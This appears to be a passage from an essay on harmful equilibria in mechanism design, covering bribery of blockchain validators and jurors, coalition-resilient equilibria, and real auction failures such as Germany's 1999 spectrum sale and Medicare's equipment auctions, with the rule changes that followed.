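With guided bribes, it is not an equilibrium for all validators to be honest, because a lone validator can take the bribe without doing any harm. It is an equilibrium for all of them to accept, because one validator's refusal can't save the currency. In other equilibria, exactly 33 validators accept and the attack fails. None of the other 67 accepts, because doing so would cost that validator 550. These equilibria are fragile, because the 67 have to know how many have accepted.

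With effective bribes, universal honesty is an equilibrium because a lone validator who accepts never gets paid, but universal acceptance is also an equilibrium. The P + epsilon pledge pays only if the attack fails. It undermines honesty as a guided bribe does, but costs the briber nothing if the attack succeeds.

In the bad equilibrium, a bribe of 1 would work as well as one of 50, so the attacker could destroy 60,000 of value for 100. Karakostas and colleagues cap the attacker's budget at what a third of the validators would lose, here 20,000, because a richer attacker could compensate enough of them. They compare the validators' total payoff in equilibrium with the highest total possible, counting bribes as income. Let α be the share of votes needed for an attack, here 1/3, and r the share of the price that remains after it, here 0.4.

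| | Guided bribes | Effective bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of stability | At most 1 + α(1 − r) = 1.2 | 1 |
| Price of anarchy | At least 1/(α + (1 − α)r) = 1.67 | Between 1.67 and about 1/r = 2.5 |

The figure of 1.2 overstates the harm in the best equilibrium because it allows for validators collecting the whole bribe budget while the currency keeps its price. The range for effective bribes assumes that validators either follow the protocol or accept the bribe. If they can also stay offline, everyone staying offline is another equilibrium, and it can be worse because nobody earns rewards. For both kinds of bribe, the price of anarchy has no upper limit if the attack can make the currency worthless.

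### Confiscating deposits and withholding rewards

Suppose each validator also deposits coins worth 320 and forfeits them if it signs both blocks. Karakostas and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium if and only if no validator is offered a bribe worth more than its deposit. A bribe of 200 no longer tempts a validator that expects everyone else to be honest.

But if the others accept, a validator who refuses gets the deposit back in coins that have lost most of their value, so the bribe only has to exceed what those coins are worth after the attack. The attacker needs to bribe 35 validators so that the remaining 34 are still enough if one refuses.

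| Share of the price that survives | What a refuser gets back | Cost of sustaining the attack with 35 validators |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 320 | 11,200 |
| 40% | 128 | 4,480 |
| 10% | 32 | 1,120 |
| 0% | 0 | Almost nothing |

The more an attack damages the currency, the less it costs to sustain. With a bribe between 128 and 320 and a price that falls to 40% of its original level, there are two equilibria, one where all validators stay honest and one where they all accept the bribe. The outcome therefore depends on what validators expect each other to do.

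Karakostas and colleagues also show that if the attacker's budget is below a third of all deposits, there is an equilibrium in which the attack fails, however the attacker divides the money. In January 2024, that limit was $21.5 billion for Ethereum, $11.6 billion for Solana and $30 million for Polkadot. A bad equilibrium can also exist below the limit. In the example, the limit is about 10,700, but a budget of 4,480 is enough to sustain the bad equilibrium.

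A system can instead withhold newly issued coins from validators who cheat, which dilutes their share of the currency. The same conditions apply, with the withheld coins in place of the deposit. Dilution avoids locking up deposits, which came to $64.6 billion on Ethereum, but issuing the coins also lowers the value of coins held by people who don't validate.

Both penalties need evidence of cheating that anyone can check later, so neither deters censorship or votes for the briber's branch in the attack that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues priced at less than 0.09 ETH. They suggest paying validators more for honest votes, but even ten times the reward would raise the price only to about 0.9 ETH, and the extra coins would add to inflation. They also propose making each block final almost immediately, which would remove the opportunity for this attack. Finally, they suggest rewarding people who expose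 bribery, but note that bribery contracts could hide who takes part.

Deposits in dollars protect better than deposits in a system's own token against bribery of many small players, but worse against one large player. A service can pay voters in its own token so that they lose if it fails, as *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* says UMA does. In the validators' example, this deters only a validator who expects to cast the deciding vote, and the token's falling price makes losing the deposit a weaker penalty. A deposit in dollars would still be worth 320 after the attack, so the bribe would have to exceed that. However, an attacker who bought control with dollar deposits could later withdraw them at full value, while one who held the token would lose along with everyone else.

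### Equilibria that survive groups

Players can also form a coalition without bribes, by agreeing on a joint plan. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which every player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

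An equilibrium σ is k-resilient if no group of up to k players gains by deviating together. In symbols, for every group C of at most k players and every joint deviation τ,

u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ) for the members i of C.

Halpern's equilibrium and honest inspection by the two inspectors are both 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. Some definitions of resilience require that no member of a coalition gains by deviating, while others require only that at least one member doesn't gain. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) calls the first version "strong".

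*Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) gives an example in which several devices in a wireless network receive a message. Each device gets 2 if at least one of them forwards it, but forwarding reduces a device's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, one device forwards and earns 1 while the others earn 2. If the forwarder swapped roles with another device, it would gain 1 and the other device would lose 1. The equilibrium is therefore not 2-resilient in the strong sense, which requires that no joint deviation by a pair benefits either member, although no pair can make both members better off.

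If members can pay one another, for example through bribes, the best test is whether the group's total payoff rises. The swap leaves the total unchanged, so it passes. Taweel and colleagues also describe contractors paid to run the same costly calculation. In one three-contractor version, each earns 10 if all are honest and 15 if all use a cheap method that is right half the time. If only some use the cheap method, the honest ones expose them and earn 20 each. A contractor who uses it alone loses 16.25, and two who use it lose 1.25 each. No pair can raise its total by deviating, but all three together can raise theirs from 30 to 45, so the employer is protected as long as at least one contractor stays honest.

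Resilience doesn't protect honest players against a player who acts unpredictably. An equilibrium is t-immune if players who stick to it are no worse off whatever up to t others do. In Halpern's example, negotiators each earn 2 if all of them stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave earn 1 and those who stay earn nothing. No group gains by leaving, so the equilibrium in which everyone stays is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't even 1-immune, because one irrational departure leaves everyone who stays with nothing. (k,t)-robustness requires both resilience and immunity.

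Except in the ordinary Nash case (k = 1, t = 0), some games have no (k,t)-robust equilibrium. A trusted mediator, who collects private information and tells each player what to do, can sometimes create one. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows when players can replace the mediator by sending messages to one another. The last column gives the largest coalition allowed with 100 players, ten of them Byzantine.

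| Number of players must exceed | What the players also need | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| 3k + 3t | Nothing | 23 |
| 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a joint strategy that punishes deviators | 34 |
| 2k + 2t | A channel that shows everyone the same message | 39 |
| k + 3t | Cryptography that players can't break | 69 |
| k + t | Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | 89 |

In the last three rows, a deviator may still gain a tiny amount. When there are too few players for a row, at least one mediated equilibrium can't be reproduced under that row's conditions, though others may be. A reviewer told that a mechanism resists coalitions should therefore ask for k, t and the assumptions behind them.

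### Juries and secret ballots

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes an arbitration system on the Solana blockchain that combines several defences. In one example, a client has placed $2,000 in escrow for a freelance developer's work but says the developer didn't deliver. Accord draws three jurors at random from people who have each deposited at least $1,000 (assuming the pool takes deposits in dollars), with chances proportional to their deposits. Jurors whose votes match the final ruling share $15 in fees and the $200 that each of the other jurors forfeits.

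Jurors vote in two steps. Each first publishes a hash of the vote, made with a secret number and the juror's own key, and later reveals the vote and the number. Jurors therefore can't copy one another or follow a large holder who votes early. The second step takes extra time, and a juror who doesn't reveal the vote forfeits $200.

This secrecy doesn't stop bribery, because a juror can show a briber the vote and the secret number, and the briber can check them against the fingerprint. Schuh suggests rewarding anyone who reports such a disclosure, with the juror paying the reward, but Accord doesn't do this yet. An attacker who makes a conditional pledge doesn't need the juror to disclose anything, because all the votes become public at the reveal.

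Suppose there are no appeals, and the client promises to pay $206 to any juror who votes for a refund, but only if the refund loses. The table shows a juror's payoff when the developer is in the right.

| The other two jurors | Vote for the developer | Vote for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote for the developer | 5 | −200 + 206 = 6 |
| Split | 107 | 107 |
| Both vote for the refund | −200 | 5 |

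A juror never does worse by voting for the refund and sometimes does better. If all three jurors vote that way, the client pays them nothing, and at most one juror could claim the $206. A larger forfeit would raise the reserve the client needs without raising the cost of a successful attack. If votes stayed secret permanently, the client would not know whom to pay. To divide the fees, however, Accord has to know how each juror voted, so it would need a way to count encrypted votes, which Schuh lists as future work.

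### Appeals and counter-pledges

Anyone can appeal an Accord ruling by paying for a larger jury, first of 7, then 15 and finally 31, so an attacker has to win over more jurors with each appeal. Payments in every round follow the final ruling, which gives an honest juror a reason to resist. If two of the first three jurors have sold their votes, the third can vote truthfully and collect $15 in fees and $400 in forfeits if an appeal overturns the ruling. If the ruling stands, the truthful juror loses $200, whereas voting with the others would have earned $5. Voting truthfully is better whenever the chance of reversal is above one third.

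Appeals to larger juries also make honest mistakes less likely if jurors are better than chance. If each juror is independently right 55% of the time, a jury of three is right 57% of the time and a jury of 31 is right 71%. If jurors are right less than half the time, larger juries do worse. Each round allows up to 72 hours for an appeal, and the person appealing pays between $75 and $315 up front, about half of it as a bond. An attacker can prevent an appeal by paying the losing party not to file one.

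The rival pledge described earlier needs a defender with enough money and a large stake in the result. A reply to *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* describes a counterattack that needs no such defender. It works if voters can appeal and the winning side shares a fixed total. Some voters then have a reason to force an appeal, hoping the attacker will run out of money in a later round and have to pay the bribes.

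Accord has both features, and the reserve an attacker needs grows quickly. On the final jury of 31, the pledge would have to be about $374, because a truthful juror can win more from the forfeits of a large minority. Up to 15 jurors could each claim it, so the client would need about $5,600 in reserve instead of $206.

### Large holders and split identities

Accord gives each juror at most one seat on a jury. Suppose a jury has three seats, 50 jurors have deposited $1,000 each, and an attacker has deposited $50,000. With one account, the attacker can hold at most one seat. If the attacker splits the money among 50 accounts, they win a majority of the seats half the time. Giving votes in proportion to money removes any gain from splitting, but it lets a large holder dominate openly.

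A cap therefore works only if identities are hard to get. An Accord jury pool can require a credential from an outside body, such as a professional society or a service that checks that each account belongs to a different person. The attacker then needs 50 credentials. But the pool now depends on the issuer, which might sell credentials carelessly, refuse honest jurors or go offline.

Larger juries protect against a holder with less than half the deposits but help one with more. A holder with 40% controls about 35% of three-person juries and 13% of 31-person juries. For a holder with 60%, the figures are 65% and 87%.

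The random draw of jurors must be hard to manipulate. On Ethereum, a validator assigned the last k blocks of a period can decide which of them to publish, and so choose among 2^k random results. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built a contract that auctions this choice. If a holder with 40% of the deposits could choose between two draws of a three-person jury, their chance of controlling the jury would rise from 35% to 58%, or to 97% with eight draws. Accord uses one random value per dispute, from a provider that must prove the value is genuine. If the provider withholds the value, the only effect is that fees are refunded.

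### Sizing the defence

The cheapest way to push a mechanism into a harmful equilibrium must cost more than the attacker would gain. Schuh applies this rule by setting a ceiling on the value of disputes, equal to the cost of buying a majority of the deposits or of bribing the juries, whichever is less. The formula for bribery assumes that the attacker buys a majority of every jury. With a first jury of J, m appeals, a fee f and a forfeit λ, this costs at least

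(J + 1)(2^(m+1) − 1)/2 × (f + λ).

In the example, the attacker needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors at $205 each, or $6,150 in all. That is about three times the $2,000 in dispute, but there are cheaper ways to attack.

| Attack | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bribe a majority of all four juries | $6,150 |
| Lose three times, appeal each time, and bribe 16 jurors on the last jury | About $3,550 |
| Bribe two of the first three jurors, and pay the developer not to appeal | About $1,370 if the developer expects a 50% chance on appeal |
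| Bribe two jurors on each of three successive juries not to reveal their votes | $1,230 |

The cost of the second attack includes $265 in jurors' fees for the three appeals and assumes that the bonds are returned. In the third, the two jurors cost $410. The developer expects to gain about $960 from an appeal (half of $2,000, minus $40 in fees) and would accept slightly more than that to give it up. This attack stops being profitable if the developer thinks the chance of winning is above about 80%. The fourth attack produces no ruling, so it helps the client only if the escrow then returns the money or the developer gives up.

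At a forfeit of $200, the last two attacks can cost less than the $2,000 an attacker might gain. A forfeit of $600 would raise their costs to about $2,170 and $3,630. Forfeits go to other jurors, so equally accurate jurors would break even on average, but an honest juror who made a mistake would lose three times as much as with a $200 forfeit. Schuh describes forfeits of 2 to 10 times the fee as common. At 10 times the fee, or $50, bribing all four juries would cost only $1,650, so this dispute would be unsafe even according to the formula.

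A successful conditional pledge costs nothing, so no forfeit can satisfy the rule against it. The designer can deter the pledge only by making failure expensive and likely enough. If failure on the last jury would cost the client the full $5,600, the pledge is worth making only when the client thinks the chance of failure is below about 26%.

The gain should also include everything the attacker would win from a single attack. An attacker who holds a majority of the deposits can decide most of a pool's open disputes and, if the deposits are in dollars, gets most of the money back afterwards. If 100 disputes like this one are open, the designer has to compare the total gain of $200,000 with the part of the cost of a majority that the attacker can't recover.

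## Auctions: harmful equilibria in practice and the rule changes that followed

Few of the attacks described so far have been publicly documented, and most of the defences exist only as calculations. Auctions have a much longer history. Governments have run them with billions at stake, seen bidders reach some of the equilibria that theorists had worked out, and changed the rules afterwards. Economists have also tested some of the same rules in laboratories, which helps to distinguish a harmful equilibrium from a run of bad luck.

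### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, as honesty is in the bridge example, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price.

Suppose three dealers value a painting at 100, 80 and 60. If all bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 80. But if the third bids 200 and the other two bid nothing, the third wins and pays nothing. Either of the others could win only by bidding more than 200 and paying 200, which is more than the painting is worth to them, so no dealer gains by changing their bid alone. In this equilibrium the painting goes to the dealer who values it least, and the seller gets nothing.

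Auctions for several units have the same problem. In *Designed to Fail*, Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman consider a buyer who accepts the lowest offers and pays every winner the lowest losing bid. In one equilibrium, the winners bid the smallest amount allowed and the losers bid the largest, so the buyer pays the maximum. They note that economists commonly discount such equilibria because they rely on dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. For the second dealer, bidding nothing is never better than bidding 80, and it is worse whenever the others bid less than 80. The third dealer's bid of 200 risks a loss if anyone else bids more than 60.

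Laboratory evidence supports this judgement when bidders act separately. Merlob, Plott and Zhang, in *The CMS Auction*, had students bid to supply seven units under the lowest-losing-bid rule. With 12 sellers, one equilibrium was for seven to bid the minimum of 50 and five to bid the maximum of 1,050, making the buyer pay 1,050 per unit. No round came close to this outcome, and in 36 of 52 rounds the price was within 5% of the competitive price.

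Collusion weakens the judgement considerably. Suppose the three dealers agree beforehand that the first should win. The first bids 100, its true value, the others bid nothing, and the price falls from 80 to zero. The agreement is self-enforcing, because neither of the others can gain by outbidding the first and paying 100. If winners had to pay their own bids, the first dealer would have to bid almost nothing to get the same bargain, and either of the others could gain by breaking the agreement and bidding slightly more.

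The usual remedy is a reserve price, the minimum the winner must pay. A reserve of 70 would not stop the dealers from colluding, but it would make them pay 70. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, describes a New Zealand sale without a reserve, where the winner bid NZ$7 million and paid the runner-up's bid of NZ$5,000. The account gives no sign of collusion, but the sale shows how little a seller may receive when the price depends only on the second-highest bid.

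### The 1999 German spectrum sale

In October 1999, Germany offered ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum to its four existing operators in a simultaneous ascending auction, in which bidding stays open on every block until nobody wants to raise any bid. Each new bid on a block had to exceed the previous one by at least 10%. Under the activity rule, a firm that reduced the number of blocks it was bidding for could not increase it again.

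Observers expected the bidding to last for days, but it ended after two rounds. The table gives the highest bids, in millions of marks per block, from *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001).

| Round | Blocks 1 to 5 | Blocks 6 to 9 | Block 10 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mannesmann, 36.36 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 2 | T-Mobil, 40.01 | No new bid | No new bid |
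| 3 | No new bid | No new bid | No new bid |

Raising 36.36 by the minimum 10% gives almost exactly 40. Klemperer reads Mannesmann's opening bids as a proposal that T-Mobil take the first five blocks at about 40 each and leave the other five alone. A T-Mobil manager denied any agreement but said the company "interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer". If T-Mobil had kept bidding on blocks 6 to 10, Mannesmann could have retaliated by driving up the price of blocks 1 to 5. The two firms paid 416 million marks in total.

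Grimm and colleagues argue that the result can arise without collusion. Suppose two firms compete for four blocks, and each values its first block at 100, its second at 70, its third at 30 and its fourth at 10. Once the price passes 30, neither firm wants a third block, so each ends up with two. A firm that foresees this has no reason to bid for three blocks earlier, because it would still end up with two and pay more for them. Both therefore bid for two blocks immediately, and the price stays at the minimum.

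The activity rule helps because a firm that cuts its demand to two blocks cannot raise it again, so its rival can safely do the same. The rule also makes threats ineffective. Suppose one firm insists on three blocks and threatens to push up the price unless the other settles for one. If the other keeps asking for two, carrying out the threat only makes the first firm pay more for the two blocks it will get anyway. In a simplified version of the auction, Grimm and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the firms equal shares, at the minimum price or one step above it. Nash equilibrium alone would allow any division that leaves neither firm with a loss.

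Their proof assumes that the firms know each other's valuations. That was plausible in Germany, where Mannesmann and T-Mobil each had about 40% of the market and needed capacity. The two smaller operators already had more spectrum of this type than the whole auction offered, and they dropped out at the opening prices. Grimm and colleagues had advised one of the bidders, so they knew the auction well but were not impartial in arguing that the outcome was innocent.

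The two explanations call for different remedies. If the digits of the bids carried an offer, the seller can require round numbers, fix the size of each increase and hide the bidders' names, as Klemperer suggests. There is evidence from an American sale in 1996 and 1997 that firms do use digits this way. U.S. West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, when it bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod then gave up on Rochester. But if Grimm and colleagues are right about Germany, preventing such signals would not have helped, because both firms would have cut their demand anyway.

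### Reserve prices and sealed final rounds

A substantial reserve price works under either explanation. In the example with four blocks, a reserve of 30 would still let the firms split the blocks equally, but they would pay as much as if they had competed until neither wanted another block. Germany's minimum was only 1 million marks for a block that sold for about 40 million. Klemperer adds that a low reserve makes sharing more attractive to a strong firm than driving its rivals out.

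Two sales of third-generation mobile licences in 2000 show that a low reserve price can cost a government revenue. In Austria, six firms competed for twelve blocks. Telekom Austria said beforehand that it would be satisfied with two, but would bid for a third if a rival did. Each firm won two blocks for little more than the reserve. In Switzerland, the field shrank from nine bidders to four in the week before the sale, partly because the government let firms join forces at the last minute. There were four licences and no bidder could win more than one, so all four sold at the reserve. According to *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2016), Austria raised 100 euros per head and Switzerland 20, compared with 615 in Germany and 650 in the United Kingdom. Investors became more sceptical about the licences during 2000, but Klemperer considers this only a small part of the explanation.

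Germany's third-generation sale was also an ascending auction. One operator privately admitted to changing the last digit of a bid as a half-serious signal that it would accept fewer blocks. The sale still raised about thirty times as much per head as the Swiss one, so signals evidently don't guarantee a low price.

Reserve prices have drawbacks too. Officials dislike them because an unsold licence looks like a failure, and bidders will ignore a reserve if they expect the seller to lower it. A badly chosen reserve can also create a harmful equilibrium. In 2000, Turkey sold two telephone licences one after the other and set the reserve for the second at the selling price of the first. One firm bid far more for the first licence than it could be worth if a rival held the second. Nobody would pay that much for the second licence, so it went unsold and the firm avoided that competition.

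Klemperer's other remedy is a hybrid called the Anglo-Dutch auction. The price rises until only two bidders are left. Each then makes a sealed bid, which can't be lower than the current price, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A firm that has tacitly agreed to share can break the agreement in the sealed round without fear of retaliation. Weaker firms have more reason to enter, because they might win the sealed round even against a rival that would always outbid them in an open auction.

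In timber sales, sealed-bid auctions attract more bidders than ascending ones and earn sellers considerably more. For a given number of bidders the difference in earnings is small, so most of the advantage seems to come from the extra bidders. In a sealed round, however, the firm with the highest value sometimes loses, and the winner can badly overpay. The Spanish bank BSCH, for example, bid over 7 billion reais for a Brazilian state bank, more than three times the next offer.

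### Uniform-price auctions for government debt and electricity

In a uniform-price auction, each bidder submits a schedule showing how many units it would buy at each price. The seller finds the highest price at which total demand covers the supply, and every winner pays that price for every unit. The main alternative is the pay-as-bid auction, in which winners pay what they bid. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) list government debt and electricity generation among the uses of both formats.

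Robert Wilson pointed out in 1979 that uniform-price auctions can have equilibria with very low prices, and Kerry Back and Jaime Zender developed the point in 1993. Suppose a government sells 100 bonds to two dealers, and each bond is worth 100 to either of them. Each dealer asks for 50 bonds at a price of 60, and for 1.25 fewer bonds for every 1 the price rises. Demand equals supply at 60, so each dealer buys 50 and makes a profit of 50 × 40 = 2,000.

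Neither dealer can raise its profit by changing only its own bids. If one bids more aggressively and pushes the price up to 61, it wins only 1.25 more bonds and earns 51.25 × 39 = 1,998.75, less than the 2,000 it earns at 60. Cutting its demand until the price falls to 59 gives the same profit, 48.75 × 41. If each dealer instead demands only 0.625 fewer bonds for every 1 that the price rises, a price of 20 is an equilibrium for the same reason. Economists call such schedules steep because they draw price on the vertical axis. The steeper a dealer's schedule, the fewer extra bonds its rival wins by pushing up the price.

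Kremer and Nyborg (2004), in *Divisible-Good Auctions*, trace the low prices to how the seller divides the units when demand at the clearing price exceeds supply. Sellers usually fill all higher bids first and share out what is left. Under that rule, a dealer who asks for all 100 bonds at 60 gets only 50, because the other dealer's higher bids take the rest. If the seller instead divides all the bonds in proportion to what each dealer asks for at the clearing price, a dealer who asks for 100 when the other asks for 50 gets two thirds of the bonds and earns about 2,667 instead of 2,000.

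If the other dealer also asks for 100 at 60, the first can ask for 100 at 60.01. The other still wants slightly less than 50 at that price, so the first takes two thirds again. The same move is profitable at any price noticeably below 100, so the low-price equilibria disappear.

Kremer and Nyborg's *Underpricing and market power in uniform price auctions* shows that a seller can also make the underpricing as small as it likes by combining small price steps with large minimum quantities. Suppose the seller keeps the usual sharing rule, and each dealer bids 100 for 49 bonds and 60 for any more it can get. The price is again 60 and each earns 2,000. If bids must be whole numbers, a dealer who raises the lower bid to 61 wins 51 bonds but earns only 1,989, so the equilibrium holds. If the price step is 0.1, the dealer can bid 60.1 and earn about 2,035, so the equilibrium fails. It also fails with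 whole-number prices if dealers must bid for bonds in lots of ten and each bids 100 for only 40, because a dealer who bids 61 then wins 60 bonds and earns 2,340.

A seller can also protect itself by keeping the right to reduce supply after seeing the bids. In the equilibrium with a price of 20, selling only 62.5 bonds would raise the price to 50 and revenue from 2,000 to 3,125. Each dealer would then get about 31 bonds, but could win nearly 69 by offering 50 for all the bonds that the other leaves, so the old schedules are no longer an equilibrium. The equilibrium at 60 survives if unsold bonds are worth nothing to the seller, because selling fewer would lower revenue. If the seller could get 80 for an unsold bond later, it would gain by cutting supply whenever the dealers' price was below 90. Klemperer notes that uncertainty about supply is enough to make collusion harder, because bidders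 can't be sure which of their high bids they will never have to pay.

The evidence that these equilibria occur is mixed. Wang and Zender show that when bidders have the same information, a uniform-price auction always has some equilibrium that earns the seller less than a pay-as-bid auction. But *A Complete Characterization of Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Uniform Price IPO Auctions* (Zhang 2006) reports that the collusive equilibria have little support from experiments or field data. Klemperer calls the US Treasury's trials of different formats inconclusive, and suggests that design matters less when many potential bidders can easily enter.

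Another reason comes from a theoretical result by Marek Pycia and Kyle Woodward, which shows that the two formats produce identical outcomes if the seller chooses the supply and the reserve price optimally. A 2015 World Economic Forum article suggests that field comparisons may find neither format clearly better because sellers put as much effort into tuning their chosen format as into choosing it.

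The problem looks worse in electricity auctions. The British regulator believed that generating companies were colluding tacitly in the wholesale market, where a few firms bid against each other repeatedly in uniform-price auctions. In March 2001 it replaced the auction with an exchange followed by pay-as-bid sealed bids. Under this rule, firms can no longer make free threats with high bids that nobody expects to pay. Klemperer doubted that the change would be enough, because the firms still met so often, and feared that it would discourage small newcomers, who can't easily judge what to bid.

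### Medicare's equipment auctions

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, uses auctions to decide what it pays for equipment such as braces and glucose monitors. In its 2009 auctions in nine metropolitan areas, CMS accepted the lowest bids until it had enough capacity to meet demand, then set the price for all winners at the median of the winning bids. Winners who didn't like the price could decline the contract.

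Suppose CMS wants seven units from twelve suppliers whose costs range from 100 to 1,000, and the lowest bid allowed is 50. The price is the median of the seven lowest bids, which is the fourth-lowest bid. If five or more suppliers bid 50, the price is 50, and no supplier can change it alone because at least four bids of 50 would remain. Since 50 is below everyone's cost, all the winners decline and CMS gets nothing.

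Such an equilibrium can't be dismissed for the usual reason, that a supplier who bids below cost in an ordinary auction risks having to sell at a loss. A supplier that can withdraw for free can bid very low and then decide whether to sell once it sees the price. Cramton and colleagues show that such bids are therefore not dominated, but that any cost of withdrawing, however small, makes them dominated again in an auction that pays the lowest losing bid.

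Merlob and colleagues tested the rules separately and together, with students as suppliers. The competitive price is the one at which the seven cheapest suppliers would sell.

| Price paid | Can winners withdraw? | Suppliers | Average units bought (of 7) | Average price as a share of the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | No | 12 | 7 | 104% |
| Lowest losing bid | Yes | 12 | 5.8 | 84% |
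| Median winning bid | No | 12 | 7 | 89% |
| Median winning bid | Yes (first run) | 12 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Median winning bid | Yes (second run) | 12 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Lowest losing bid | No | 16 | 7 | 101% |
| Median winning bid | Yes | 16 | 1.7 | 33% |

The buyer got nothing in one of every five rounds under the full Medicare rules. About a fifth of all bids were at or near the minimum, mostly from suppliers with high costs. The share of these low bids rose from 12% in the first run with 12 suppliers to 26% in the second. When Merlob and colleagues charged suppliers 50 to take part, the low bids disappeared, which suggests that suppliers had made them because they were free, not out of spite.

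Each rule caused trouble on its own. Median pricing with binding bids filled every order, but only because the students had to take part and sometimes had to sell at a loss. Real suppliers would probably stay away. The students also played the auctions in a fixed order, with the version that combined withdrawals and the lowest-losing-bid price last, so habits from the earlier auctions may have made that version look worse.

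The actual results seem to have been less severe than those in the laboratory. CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies Competitive Bidding Program* (2025) reports that years of claims data on hospital stays and emergency visits show no harm to patients' health. Real suppliers also faced limits on how low they could bid, and according to Merlob and colleagues, CMS could adjust suppliers' quantities before it set the price. Still, CMS has since changed both rules that the experiment tested.

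| Auctions | Price paid to winners | Cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | Median winning bid | None |
| 2021 | Highest winning bid | Bond of $50,000 per area |
| 2028 | 75th percentile of winning bids | Bond of $50,000 per area, or a single bond of $100,000 for nationwide auctions |

The bond addresses the cause of the problem, because a bidder who turns down a contract can forfeit it. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, it doesn't seem to have driven small firms away. CMS (2026) doubled the bond for nationwide auctions to deter insincere bids, but also reduced the requirement to one bond per bidder, however many of those auctions the bidder enters. A firm that enters several therefore has less at stake in each than the new amount suggests.

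The new pricing rule of 2021 fixed one problem but seems to have created another. Every winner now received at least its own bid, so none had a reason to refuse a contract, but one unusually high bid could set the price for everyone. CMS awarded contracts only for back and knee braces and dropped 13 other product categories because it didn't expect them to save as much as it wanted. CMS changed several other rules at the same time, so the pricing rule may not be the only cause. According to Mondaq's *Major Policy Changes Proposed for Medicare Payment Accreditation and Prior Authorization*, though, CMS found that outlying bids had skewed prices in that round. In 2025 it proposed either going back to the median or using the 75th percentile, and chose the 75th percentile.

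With seven winners, it takes four bids at the minimum to pull the median down to the minimum, six to pull down the 75th percentile, and all seven to pull down the highest bid. The new rule is therefore harder to push down than the median, and a single high bid affects it less than in 2021. About a quarter of the winners will still have to accept less than they bid or risk their bond. Cramton and colleagues had recommended binding bids and a price equal to the lowest losing bid, which CMS has not adopted. There is no evidence yet on how the new rule works in practice. Registration runs from December 1, 2026 to February 1, 2027 (Wolfson 2026, *CMS Posts Competitive Bidding Registration Tools*), and the new prices take effect by January 2028.

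### Which predicted equilibria appeared

The risk players take by playing their part in a harmful equilibrium appears to matter more than whether the equilibrium exists. Under the lowest-losing-bid rule, the laboratory sellers could have reached an absurd price, but only if some of them made bids that could lose them money, and the price stayed competitive. Once withdrawal was free, low bids spread even though the group as a whole suffered. Risk dominance accounts for part of this, but it considers a player's average payoff over what others might do, whereas the Medicare bidders could not lose whatever the others did.

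Bidders also need to settle on the same equilibrium. The German and Austrian bidders could divide the blocks equally, and there were only two serious bidders in Germany and six in Austria. The two bond dealers have endless possible prices and no obvious one to aim for, and a real debt auction has many more bidders. That may be why steep bidding is hard to find in debt auctions, and why the best-known suspicions concern an electricity market where the same few firms met repeatedly.

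Klemperer collected auctions that had gone badly, so these cases are not a fair sample, and the German result fits two theories equally well. The laboratory sessions give cleaner evidence, and they show the problem getting worse with practice. The students bought 4.2 units in their first run under the Medicare rules and 2.2 in their second. A mechanism may therefore work well the first time only because its participants haven't yet found the harmful equilibrium.
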